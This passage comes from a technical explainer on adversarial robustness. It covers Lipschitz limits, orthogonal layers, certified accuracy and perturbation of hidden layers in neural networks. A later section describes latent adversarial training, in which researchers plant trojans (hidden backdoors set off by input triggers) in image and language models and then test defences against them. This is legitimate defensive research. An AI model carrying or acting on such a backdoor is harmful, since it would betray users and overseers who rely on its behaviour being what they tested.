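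But the MNIST units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest another cause. The hidden signals had a higher stable rank when p was larger, meaning they spread over more directions. This fits Nar and Sastry's view that low-dimensional signals make a network fragile. However, raising p changes both the shape of the activation function and the stable rank, so the experiment cannot show which improved robustness.

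### Penalising the slope around the data

Adversarial training can distinguish between networks that a weight penalty ranks in the wrong order. Each of the three earlier networks, trained on 100 perpendicular points, gives a positive point a score of 1 before the attack. The attacker can then move that point by a Euclidean distance of 1.

| Network | Sum of squared weights and offsets | Lowest score under attack | Largest squared error under attack |
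| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unit per point, with negative offsets | 204 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| One unit per point, without offsets | 20 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| One unit per class, without offsets | 2.8 | 0 | 1 |

Weight decay prefers the network at the bottom of the table, while the loss in adversarial training prefers the one at the top.

For a small perturbation, adversarial training acts as a penalty on the slope of the score at each training point. With squared error, the loss becomes approximately

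(|r| + ε‖∇f(x)‖)²,

where ∇f(x) is the slope of the score f with respect to the input. In a linear model, the slope is w everywhere, which gives the earlier formula. In a ReLU network, it is the product of the weight matrices after removing every unit that is inactive at x. This makes the penalty data-dependent, since the same weights can produce a small slope at one image and a large slope at another. A sum of squared weights counts every unit equally, including the many that are inactive near a given image.

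Measuring the slope only at the training point can still miss a weakness. In the network with one unit per point and no offsets, the 99 other units are at their thresholds. If we treat them as inactive, the slope is 0.1, half that of the robust network. But a perturbation of any length activates the units of the opposite class, and the slope is then about 0.71. Adversarial training detects this weakness because it evaluates the network at the perturbed input, so it penalises changes in the score across the whole neighbourhood as well as at its centre.

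## Limits on the Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training penalises steepness near the training points, so it depends on the data. An engineer can instead limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, which bounds the slope at every input. The weight matrices are enough to enforce this limit, so it is a data-independent regulariser.

The limit also restrains weights that the training data leave undetermined. In the earlier ReLU network with the idle weight of −20, adding 0.1 to both coordinates, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.14, lowered the score from 0.5 to −1.4. In a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the same perturbation could lower the score by at most 0.14, to 0.36, even if no training point activated the idle unit. Persistent excitation would let the data determine the weight's value, which the Lipschitz limit does not do.

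### A robust function for any separated training set

A limit is useful only if some function within it classifies the data correctly. Suppose that every positive training point is at least 2r from every negative one, and let

f(x) = ½ (distance to the nearest negative point − distance to the nearest positive point).

When x moves, each of the two distances changes by at most the length of the move, and so does half their difference, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1. At a positive training point, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least r. Moving the point by less than r therefore cannot bring the score down to zero. The same holds for negative points with the signs reversed.

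*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) gave a similar construction for finite training sets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proved a version for any number of classes and any way of measuring distance. No classifier can achieve a larger margin than f for the closest pair of points with opposite labels, because their midpoint can have only one label. For the earlier points (11, 1) and (9, 1), the boundary of f is the line x₁ = 10 and the margin is 1, whereas cross-entropy gave a margin of 0.196.

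The constraint does not depend on the data, which enter through the loss. The loss max(0, r − y·f(x)) is zero when a point has a score of at least r on the correct side. The distance function makes this loss zero at every training point. Conversely, any function that does so with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a margin of at least r at every training point. An ordinary loss on unaltered images, combined with a limit on the weights, can therefore make the whole training set robust, provided that the network can represent such a function and training finds it.

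Real images from different classes are far enough apart for this. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the maximum norm, so r is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, or 0.031. For MNIST the smallest such distance was 0.737, and the typical budget is 0.1.

### The product of the layer norms

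A layer Wx + b multiplies the length of the difference between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. A ReLU never enlarges a difference. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the spectral norms of its layers.

A penalty on spectral norms differs from weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. A 100-by-100 identity matrix passes every signal on unchanged and has a spectral norm of 1, but its squared weights add up to 100. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) penalises large spectral norms and reports better accuracy on new data. *Parseval Networks* (2017) regularises each layer to control the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and reports notable improvements on adversarial examples with no loss of accuracy on unaltered ones.

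The product can greatly overstate the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose that two successive linear layers multiply by

A = [10, 0; 0, 0.1] and B = [0.1, 0; 0, 10],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But BA is the identity matrix, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is loose because A stretches the first coordinate and B the second. For a score of 1, it guarantees a distance of only 0.01 to the boundary when the true guarantee is 1.

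ReLU units are a second reason the bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. Huster and colleagues consider the absolute value |x|, which a network can compute as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer multiplies x by the column (1, −1), and the second multiplies the result by the row (1, 1). Both matrices have a spectral norm of √2, so the bound is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. The bound doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never active together. A chain of ten such networks still computes |x|, but its bound is 1,024.

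Huster and colleagues proved that in the maximum norm no ReLU network can compute |x| with a product bound below 2. A penalty on the product therefore discourages functions that bend, even if they are not steep. When Huster and colleagues applied such a penalty to two-layer MNIST networks, increasing it at first enlarged the region they could certify, but further increases did not help and lowered accuracy. They argued that researchers needed network designs with tighter bounds, and much of the later progress has come from such designs.

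### Orthogonal layers

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity, so it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal and has a spectral norm of exactly 1, so a mismatch like the one between A and B cannot arise. Capping only the largest singular value at 1 would be less effective, because the layers could still shrink the signal in some directions. If each of ten layers halved the signal in the same direction, about a thousandth of it would reach the output. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies Lipschitz limits to object detection, keeps all the singular values close to 1 because small ones weaken the gradients during training.

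Square orthogonal matrices always have full rank, so their weights cannot collapse in the way that Nar and Sastry describe. However, the Lipschitz limit alone accounts for the guarantees, so they don't show that high rank causes robustness.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build orthogonal matrices with the formula

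W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), then W = [0, −1; −1, 0], which sends (3, 4) to (−4, −3). Both vectors have length 5. Any V with independent columns gives an orthogonal W, so gradient descent can adjust V without exceeding the limit.

Some earlier methods only approximate an orthogonal matrix, and Lai and colleagues warn that layers built this way can exceed the intended limit. Programming errors can also cause a layer to exceed it. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) report in *Orthogonium* that their tests found critical errors in existing implementations. A guarantee based on the wrong Lipschitz constant is invalid, so the code needs to be checked as carefully as the theorem.

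*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) adjusts the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies a matrix by another that is very nearly orthogonal, and after each pass through the data the program replaces the result with the closest exactly orthogonal matrix. *LipNeXt* also replaces the ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some signals and leaves the rest unchanged. Such a layer can compute |x| with a bound of 1 instead of 2. The method requires little enough computation to be used for networks with up to two billion weights.

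### From a score gap to a certificate

A network with several classes produces a score for each. Let M be the gap between the highest score and the next highest, and let L be a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, measured in the Euclidean norm. No perturbation shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the leading score falls and its rival rises by the same amount. If the scores are 2.1 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog" and L is 1, the certified radius is 0.7/1.414, or 0.495.

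Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relationship to calculate guarantees and trained networks to make those guarantees larger. The calculation needs only one pass through the network, whereas randomised smoothing needs many noisy copies of each image. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certificate proves a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's prediction is both correct and certified at a given radius.

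The next table gives some of the best results from 2025 and 2026, as percentages of test images. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network, and LipNeXt is Hu and colleagues'. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. All radii are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Diffusion models produced the generated images.

| Data set | Network | Generated training images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
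| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million weights | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million weights | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million weights | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million weights | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million weights | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
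| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million weights | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-weight network for a Euclidean radius of 1 on ImageNet. It correctly classified 41.0 per cent of unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent.

### The choice of norm

A radius of 36/255 is a Euclidean length, so it can't be compared directly with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which limits the change to each pixel value. A perturbation of length 36/255, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by only 0.65/255. A certificate that covered every perturbation within the usual budget would need a Euclidean radius of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table.

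Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. So it would be wrong to rank LipNeXt's 81.7 per cent against scores that other researchers obtained by attacking their networks at 8/255.

A Euclidean limit offers little protection in the maximum norm, as the earlier linear classifier with evenly spread weights showed. An engineer could limit the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm instead. A layer's norm is then the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix.

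Orthogonal layers do not make this bound tight. Ten rotations by 45 degrees add up to a quarter turn, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the bound is 32 because each rotation has a maximum norm of 1.41. Huster and colleagues also found the maximum-norm penalty difficult to optimise for deeper networks. The distance function works in either norm, so the difficulty is in building and training the network.

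### Accuracy depends on the loss

A limit on the Lipschitz constant does not rule out any decision boundary, because scaling down all of a network's scores lowers the constant without changing the predictions. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Pay attention to your loss*. They trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it reached 99.96 per cent accuracy on them.

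What the limit does is give the scores a unit of distance. A point 0.1 from the boundary can't have a score above 0.1, so training can no longer reduce the loss by multiplying all the scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that without a limit, driving cross-entropy to zero makes the Lipschitz constant grow indefinitely. With a limit, the result depends heavily on a number τ in the loss

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))).

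Suppose training could move the boundary either to correct a misclassified point, raising its score from −0.1 to 0.1, or to raise the score of a correctly classified point from 1 to 2. With τ = 1, the first change reduces the loss by 0.10 and the second by 0.19, so training may leave the first point misclassified to increase the margin of the second. With τ = 100, the first reduces the loss by 10 and the second by almost nothing. Training then mainly improves accuracy, but points with scores above about 0.05 hardly affect it, so it does little to widen their margins further.

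Multiplying the scores by τ has the same effect on training as changing the Lipschitz limit from 1 to τ. The effect of a limit of 1 therefore depends on τ, which determines how much accuracy the network gives up for robustness. Béthune and colleagues blame the default τ = 1 for part of the poor accuracy that other researchers had reported. With a suitably tuned loss, their small network reached 88.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average score in favour of the correct class. They prove that for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, this gives a classifier that is wrong almost half the time.

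On ImageNet, the LipNeXt network trained for a radius of 1 was 16 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the one trained for 36/255. A better loss function can reduce this drop in accuracy. Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a Lipschitz limit cannot give every image a large margin, so their loss function gives less weight to images that already have one. For BRONet on ImageNet without generated images, this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 48.8 to 49.3 per cent and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.5 to 19.6 per cent.

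### Steepness far from the data

A global limit also applies to inputs that never occur. In the earlier example with 100 training points in 100 dimensions, each point had the value 10 in its own coordinate and zero elsewhere. The table compares the three networks from that example with the distance function, with each function scaled so that its training scores are 1 or −1.

| Function | Lipschitz constant | Certified distance | Distance an attacker needs |
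| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unit per point, with negative offsets | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| One unit per point, without offsets | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, without offsets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance function | 0.14 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The most robust of the three networks has the weakest certificate. Near each training point, only one of its units is active and the network's slope is 0.2. Where every coordinate is above 5, all 100 units are active and the slope is 2, but no training point is near this region. A limit on the global Lipschitz constant is therefore no better than weight decay at choosing among these three networks. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) lists the conservatism of the global Lipschitz constant among the limitations of its method.

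The distance function has a better certificate and a better true margin than all three. Béthune and colleagues note that networks with a suitable activation function can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A global limit therefore need not prevent a sufficiently flexible network from reaching the most robust solution, although it may prevent a simple two-layer ReLU network from doing so.

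### New images

The distance function is a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it may mislabel new images. Suppose a new photograph of a cat is 0.5 from the nearest cat in the training set and 0.4 from the nearest dog. Its score is then 0.05 on the dog side. Huster and colleagues expect the function in their proof to generalise poorly for this reason. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 test images are at least 0.220 from every training image of another class, but the nearest training image can still be of the wrong class.

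The limit alone does little to determine which labels new images should have. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions has room for more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ points at least 0.2 apart. By the distance construction, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can give these points any labels, with a margin of 0.1 at each. Béthune and colleagues prove that, under a fixed limit, the training loss approaches the test loss as the training set grows. But their bounds on the number of images needed to learn with a fixed margin grow exponentially with the dimension. For photographs, successful generalisation must also come from the structure of the images and the design of the network.

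Adding 4 million generated images to BRONet's CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 42.5 to 54.5 per cent, with a network of the same size. This is strong evidence that a larger training set can make a deep network more robust, because the gain does not depend on the strength of any attack.

When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights without adding training images, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. They attribute such declines to overfitting on a small data set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), whose experiments mostly use classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, also stresses the amount of training data.

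### How many weights a smooth fit needs

A network may also need many weights to fit its training data with a small Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study networks with p weights trained on n points in d dimensions. If the labels contain random noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

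√(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit. Keeping the constant near 1 therefore takes about nd weights, whereas fitting n labels generally takes only about n.

The theorem assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at most inputs, as is true of points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Such a function is unlikely to fit random labels of +1 and −1. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so if p is less than about nd/L², probably none of them fits all the labels.

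About nd weights are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function from n(d + 1) numbers, the coordinates and labels of the training points. The distance function needs the same information.

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, within the range of network sizes in the table. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion weights, more than LipNeXt's two billion. They call this kind of estimate highly speculative, because the relevant dimension of photographs is uncertain and the theorem leaves out constants. The estimate may still help explain why certified accuracy is much lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

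The theorem does not rule out a robust smaller network that leaves noisy labels unfitted. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the loss reaches the noise level. They also prove that the assumption about weight size is necessary for three-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the two-layer case, which they left open.

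### Whether a data-independent regulariser exists

A data-independent regulariser for neural networks does exist for small Euclidean budgets, although Nar and Sastry wrote that one "may not exist". The Lipschitz limit in LipNeXt depends only on the network's weights and fixed design, and the network has a certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255.

Scaling a network down lowers its Lipschitz constant without changing its decision boundary, so their objection that any bound on the weights excludes the best solution for cross-entropy does not count against a Lipschitz limit. The engineer can use a margin-based loss or a larger τ to direct training toward a good boundary within the limit.

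The limit counts as a regulariser under Nar and Sastry's definition, which requires only the penalty or constraint to be independent of the data. The limit does need a suitable loss, as the effect of τ shows, and the loss depends on the data, but every regulariser is used with a loss. Their claim would be more defensible if it said that no limit on the weights guarantees robustness at useful accuracy for every loss and training set.

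The question remains open for the usual maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The distances between CIFAR-10 images show that a suitable function exists for the training set, but the certificates of BRONet and LipNeXt cover only much smaller perturbations. Neither result shows that training can find a function that remains accurate on new images at that budget.

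## Perturbing the hidden layers during training

Limiting the Lipschitz constant restrains the weights that the training data leave undetermined. Nar and Sastry propose determining those weights instead. If a later layer learns too little because the signals reaching it occupy only a few dimensions, their method alters those signals directly during training.

### Algorithm 1

The method adds a perturbation to every signal that enters a matrix multiplication. Layer j then computes

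h_j = σ(W_j(h_{j−1} + d_j) + b_j),

where h₀ is the input image, σ is the nonlinear step and d_j is a perturbation within a chosen radius ε. Training repeats five steps:

1. Choose a training point x with target y at random.
2. Search for the set of perturbations, one for each layer, that makes the output as high as possible.
3. Search for the set that makes the output as low as possible.
4. Add the squared errors of these two outputs, both measured against the same target y, and calculate the gradient with respect to the weights.
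5. Average this gradient with the previous update, as gradient descent with momentum does, and move the weights a small step against the result.

Steps 2 and 3 extend the two extreme perturbations of Theorem 6 from linear regression to deep networks. A formula gives these perturbations for a linear model, but in a deep network the training algorithm has to search for them. If each search takes several gradient steps, an update takes several times as much computation as in ordinary training.

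The earlier ReLU network with an idle weight of −20 shows what the hidden perturbations add. Its score is max(0, x₁) − 20 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3) − 1, and the second unit is inactive at every training point. The score at (1.5, 1.4) is 0.5, and perturbing only the input, by up to 0.02 per coordinate, gives scores between 0.48 and 0.52. The second unit stays inactive, so its weight of −20 receives no gradient. Also perturbing the two hidden signals by up to 0.02 widens the range to between 0.06 and 0.94, mostly because of the idle weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum, one update changes this weight to about −19.9965, and later updates continue to shrink it.

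For small perturbations in the maximum norm, the average of the two squared errors is approximately

r² + ε²(‖g₁‖₁ + ‖g₂‖₁ + … + ‖g_L‖₁)²,

where r is the error without perturbations and g_j is the slope of the output with respect to the signals entering layer j. If the last layer is linear, g_L consists of that layer's weights. Perturbing only the last hidden layer is then exactly equivalent to a penalty of ε²‖W_L‖₁² per training point, which is a data-independent regulariser. The slopes at earlier layers depend on which units an image activates, so the method as a whole depends on the data.

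The perturbations may not provide persistent excitation in the strict sense. At a linear last layer, each hidden signal moves by +ε or −ε according to the sign of its weight, and this pattern is the same for every training image. If the original signals lie on a line, perturbing this layer alone makes them span at most a plane at any one step, however many units the layer has. The method can still shrink every idle weight, because it perturbs the signal entering each nonzero weight.

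### Horses and planes

Nar and Sastry tested Algorithm 1 on the horse and plane images of CIFAR-10, using a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. During training, they perturbed every layer with a maximum-norm radius of 0.005, 0.010 or 0.020. They then used PGD to estimate the smallest change to each input image that caused a misclassification. On their scale, a change of 1 turns a white pixel mid-grey. If the training radius uses the same scale, 0.020 is about 2.6/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, a third of the usual perturbation budget.

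Even small perturbations clearly enlarged the margins of the training images. With perturbations of 0.020, the network could no longer fit all the training images, but it had the largest margins on test images.

In the earlier comparison at a radius of 0.020, training and test margins agreed more closely when the perturbations covered all layers instead of the input alone. Smaller training margins would also narrow the gap, so closer agreement does not by itself show greater robustness. Perturbing all layers also makes the total perturbation stronger. In the example above, perturbing both layers moved the score by up to 0.44, while perturbing the input alone moved it by up to 0.02. A fairer comparison would have included input perturbations with a larger radius.

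The experiment covers one small network, two classes and one attack. Nar and Sastry outline two ways to handle more classes, but don't test either. One uses a hierarchy of two-class networks, so four decisions can identify one of ten classes. The other gives each class a target vector, with all the targets equally far apart. The training algorithm then searches for the direction in which perturbations can move the output furthest and perturbs the signals both ways along it.

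### A cheaper version with ten classes

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, perturb the hidden layers without any search. Their method stores the gradient that each batch of images produces at each hidden layer, and uses the signs of its entries to perturb the signals of the next batch. Training already calculates these gradients, so the perturbations need almost no extra computation. Successive batches mostly contain different classes, and the stored gradients tend to push an image's signals towards another class.

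At a strength of 0.1, these perturbations from stored gradients reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.4 to 21.7 per cent, whereas a one-step attack on the images reduced it to 41.6 per cent. Applying the stored gradients to the input alone had almost no effect, so the drop in accuracy came from perturbing the hidden layers.

The main aim was to improve accuracy on unaltered images. Averaged over five runs, the accuracy of a 56-layer ResNet rose from 91.5 to 94.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2 to 71.4 per cent on CIFAR-100. The next table compares several versions of the method, without data augmentation, by the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly. The attack takes one step.

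| What training perturbs | Source of the perturbation | Training loss includes unperturbed signals | No attack | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | – | 89.4 | 67.5 | 49.6 | 34.7 |
| Input | Current batch | Yes | 88.7 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 77.1 |
| Hidden layers | Current batch | Yes | 90.9 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| Hidden layers | Previous batch | No | 91.2 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 68.4 |
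| Hidden layers | Previous batch | Yes | 91.5 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 64.8 |

All three hidden-layer versions improved accuracy on unaltered images, whereas input perturbations slightly reduced it. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa describe the hidden-layer versions' loss of accuracy under attack, relative to input perturbations, as marginal. That is fair for small budgets, and two of the versions did slightly better at 0.02, but at 0.1 the hidden-layer versions were 7 to 12 points worse. They were still far more accurate under attack than ordinary training, but a one-step attack is too weak to establish how robust any of these networks is. No version perturbs both the input and the hidden layers, so the comparison does not test whether adding hidden perturbations improves ordinary adversarial training.

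### The scale of the hidden signals

A fixed radius works less well in the hidden layers than at the input because a ReLU network can multiply its hidden signals by 100 and divide the next layer's weights by 100 without changing the function it computes. In the example with the idle weight, the outer weights become 0.01 and −0.2, so a hidden perturbation of 0.02 moves the score by only 0.0042 instead of 0.42. The earlier adversarial example, which adds 0.1 to both input coordinates, still works. Algorithm 1 therefore rewards a change that makes the network look more stable without making it more robust.

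Nar and Sastry note that the hidden signals keep growing under cross-entropy loss, so perturbations of a fixed size eventually have no effect. They suggest multiplying the signals by a perturbation instead of adding one.

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, measure hidden perturbations relative to the size of the signals. They write a network as a chain of functions f₁ to f_k and perturb the output of each:

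h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}) + δ_i‖h_{i−1}‖.

The all-layer margin m of a point is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_k‖²) that makes the network misclassify it. The margin is zero if the network already misclassifies the point. Adding a matrix of spectral norm s to a layer's weight matrix can move the layer's output by up to s‖h_{i−1}‖, so δ_i also measures how much the layer's weights would have to change to have the same effect.

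A large all-layer margin guarantees a margin in the input space. If an attacker changes the image x by Δx, the output of the first matrix W₁ changes by W₁Δx, which corresponds to δ₁ = W₁Δx/‖x‖. An attack that succeeds must therefore have a Euclidean length of at least

m‖x‖ / ‖W₁‖,

where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm. With m = 0.1, an image of length 30 and a spectral norm of 2, the guaranteed distance would be 1.5. But the all-layer margin is hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so this does not provide a practical certificate.

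Wei and Ma use the all-layer margin to bound the error on new data. For a network that fits every training point, they prove that the test error is at most roughly

(sum of the layers' complexities / √n) × (root mean square of 1/m over the training points),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a small extra term. Here n is the number of training points, and the complexity of a layer grows with the size of its weights. The layers' complexities add up, whereas in bounds based on the output score alone, similar quantities multiply. Ten layers that each contribute a factor of 2 would give 20 in a sum and 1,024 in a product.

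A version of the theorem for adversarial examples replaces m with the smallest all-layer margin that an attacker can produce within the perturbation budget. It assumes that the network classifies every perturbed training image correctly. If these margins stay the same, quadrupling the number of independent training points halves the bound. More data can therefore improve the guarantee for a deep network if training also keeps its hidden layers stable.

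### Training for a larger all-layer margin

To increase the all-layer margin, Wei and Ma look for perturbations δ that raise the cross-entropy loss minus λ‖δ‖², then train the weights on the perturbed signals. The subtracted term keeps the perturbations small. In their experiments, the search took a single gradient step. The method multiplies each perturbation by the length of the signal it alters, so scaling up the hidden signals gives a network no protection.

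They also combined the method with adversarial training, using PGD to perturb the input at the same time. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 validation images for two wide residual networks. The attack in the last two rows was 50-step PGD with ten random restarts and a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training and test | Error without hidden perturbations | Error with hidden perturbations |
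| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 layers | Ordinary training, unaltered images | 3.82% | 3.00% |
| 28 layers | The same, without data augmentation | 8.28% | 6.47% |
| 28 layers | The same, with 20% random labels | 8.17% | 6.01% |
| 16 layers | Adversarial training, images under attack | 48.75% | 45.94% |
| 28 layers | Adversarial training, images under attack | 45.47% | 42.38% |

The last two rows are the best evidence here that hidden perturbations help beyond what input perturbations achieve. Unlike the experiment with horses and planes, they involve ten classes, large networks and the usual budget. The gain is about three percentage points, but the networks still misclassify more than 40 per cent of the images under attack, including those they already got wrong without it. Wei and Ma report the best validation result from each training run, and the results on unaltered images come from single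 runs, so differences of a fraction of a point may not be reliable.

On unaltered images, data augmentation alone reduced the error from 8.28 per cent to 3.82 per cent, while hidden perturbations alone reduced it only to 6.47 per cent. Using both gave the lowest error.

### Latent adversarial training

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where it is called latent adversarial training and serves a different purpose. Engineers can list small changes to an image in advance, but not every prompt that might make a language model misbehave. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturb the hidden layers to defend against failures for which they have no examples.

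They split the network into an early part f and a later part g, and minimise

Σ max L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ),

where L is the loss and the maximum covers all perturbations δᵢ within a given radius. Unlike Algorithm 1, this perturbs only one hidden layer and leaves the input alone. They do not expect a real attacker to have access to that layer. Their hypothesis is that a failure may be hard to trigger by searching the inputs but easier to trigger from inside the network, where the signals are more compressed and abstract. Some hidden perturbations produce signals that no real input could cause. To limit this, the method keeps each perturbed value within the range that the unperturbed signals cover in the current batch.

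In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first planted trojans, hidden faults that a particular trigger in the input sets off. They then trained the network further on clean data, using input perturbations, adversarial hidden perturbations or random hidden perturbations of the same size. For each method, they varied the perturbation radius and recorded the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness.

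In image classification, latent adversarial training gave all the best combinations. The test used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 18 kinds of attack that none of the methods had trained on. Latent adversarial training increased the area under the curve of best combinations 68 per cent more than input perturbations did, both for these attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of an image, its advantage was only 1.5 per cent. Most networks trained on input perturbations became more vulnerable to the new attacks.

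The gains were much smaller for a language model that classified whether a text described someone being injured. The "input" perturbations altered the vectors that represent the words, because gradients cannot directly change words. Perturbing the third of 24 hidden layers gave an advantage of 1.1 per cent against adversarial texts written by people and 1.0 per cent against trojans, but it was not better at every balance between accuracy and robustness.

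Casper and colleagues report that the method usually helped in text generation too, but they found that in some configurations, either kind of adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan. In 2024, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues developed a targeted version, which perturbs the hidden layers to elicit particular harmful behaviours instead of just to increase the loss.

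### Excitation or stability

All these results concern whether hidden perturbations help, and none isolates excitation as the cause. Nar and Sastry did not measure the rank of the hidden signals after training with Algorithm 1, or check whether robustness improved most where excitation had been weakest. Testing their explanation would require perturbations that cover different numbers of directions but have the same effect on the output.

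Wei and Ma's theorem gives another possible explanation of the results with horses and planes. If perturbing the hidden layers makes the network more stable around the training images, the all-layer margin grows and the bound on test error falls. This could bring training and test behaviour closer together whatever the rank of the hidden signals.

Comparisons with random perturbations also suggest that exciting many directions is not enough. Random noise in a hidden layer excites every direction, so it should work well if that were the main benefit. Yet in the image experiment of Casper and colleagues, random hidden perturbations never gave one of the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. Wei and Ma similarly found that dropout, which randomly switches off hidden signals, improved accuracy less than their adversarial perturbations. These comparisons do not refute the excitation explanation,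 because random noise in a hidden layer, like noise on the input, is weak in the direction that affects the output most.

Two studies measured the hidden signals, and both found them more concentrated. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa trained a small network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and calculated how strongly its hidden signals responded to each direction of change in the input. After training with hidden perturbations, fewer directions produced a strong response than after ordinary training, and test accuracy rose from 39.5 to 43.3 per cent. Training with input perturbations reduced the response even more, including in the strongest directions.

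Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined Llama 2 7B, a language model trained to refuse harmful requests. They compared the model's hidden signals for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Two directions accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in the differences between the paired signals in the original model, about 74 per cent after latent adversarial training at the fourth layer, and about 49 per cent after adversarial training that perturbed the word vectors instead.

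These measurements describe a trained network's unperturbed signals, whereas Nar and Sastry's explanation concerns the perturbed signals that reach the weights during training. Perturbing the hidden layers could therefore excite the weights and still leave the trained network with signals in fewer dimensions. If so, low-dimensional signals in a trained network do not by themselves indicate fragility.

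## Other explanations of adversarial vulnerability

Salvatore and colleagues note in their review that researchers have proposed several other causes of adversarial examples and have not agreed on any of them. These explanations imply different things about data augmentation and weight penalties. More data should help if networks are fragile because they still make ordinary errors, but more images of the same kind may change nothing if the cause is delicate patterns in the images that really predict the class.

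### Many small changes that add up

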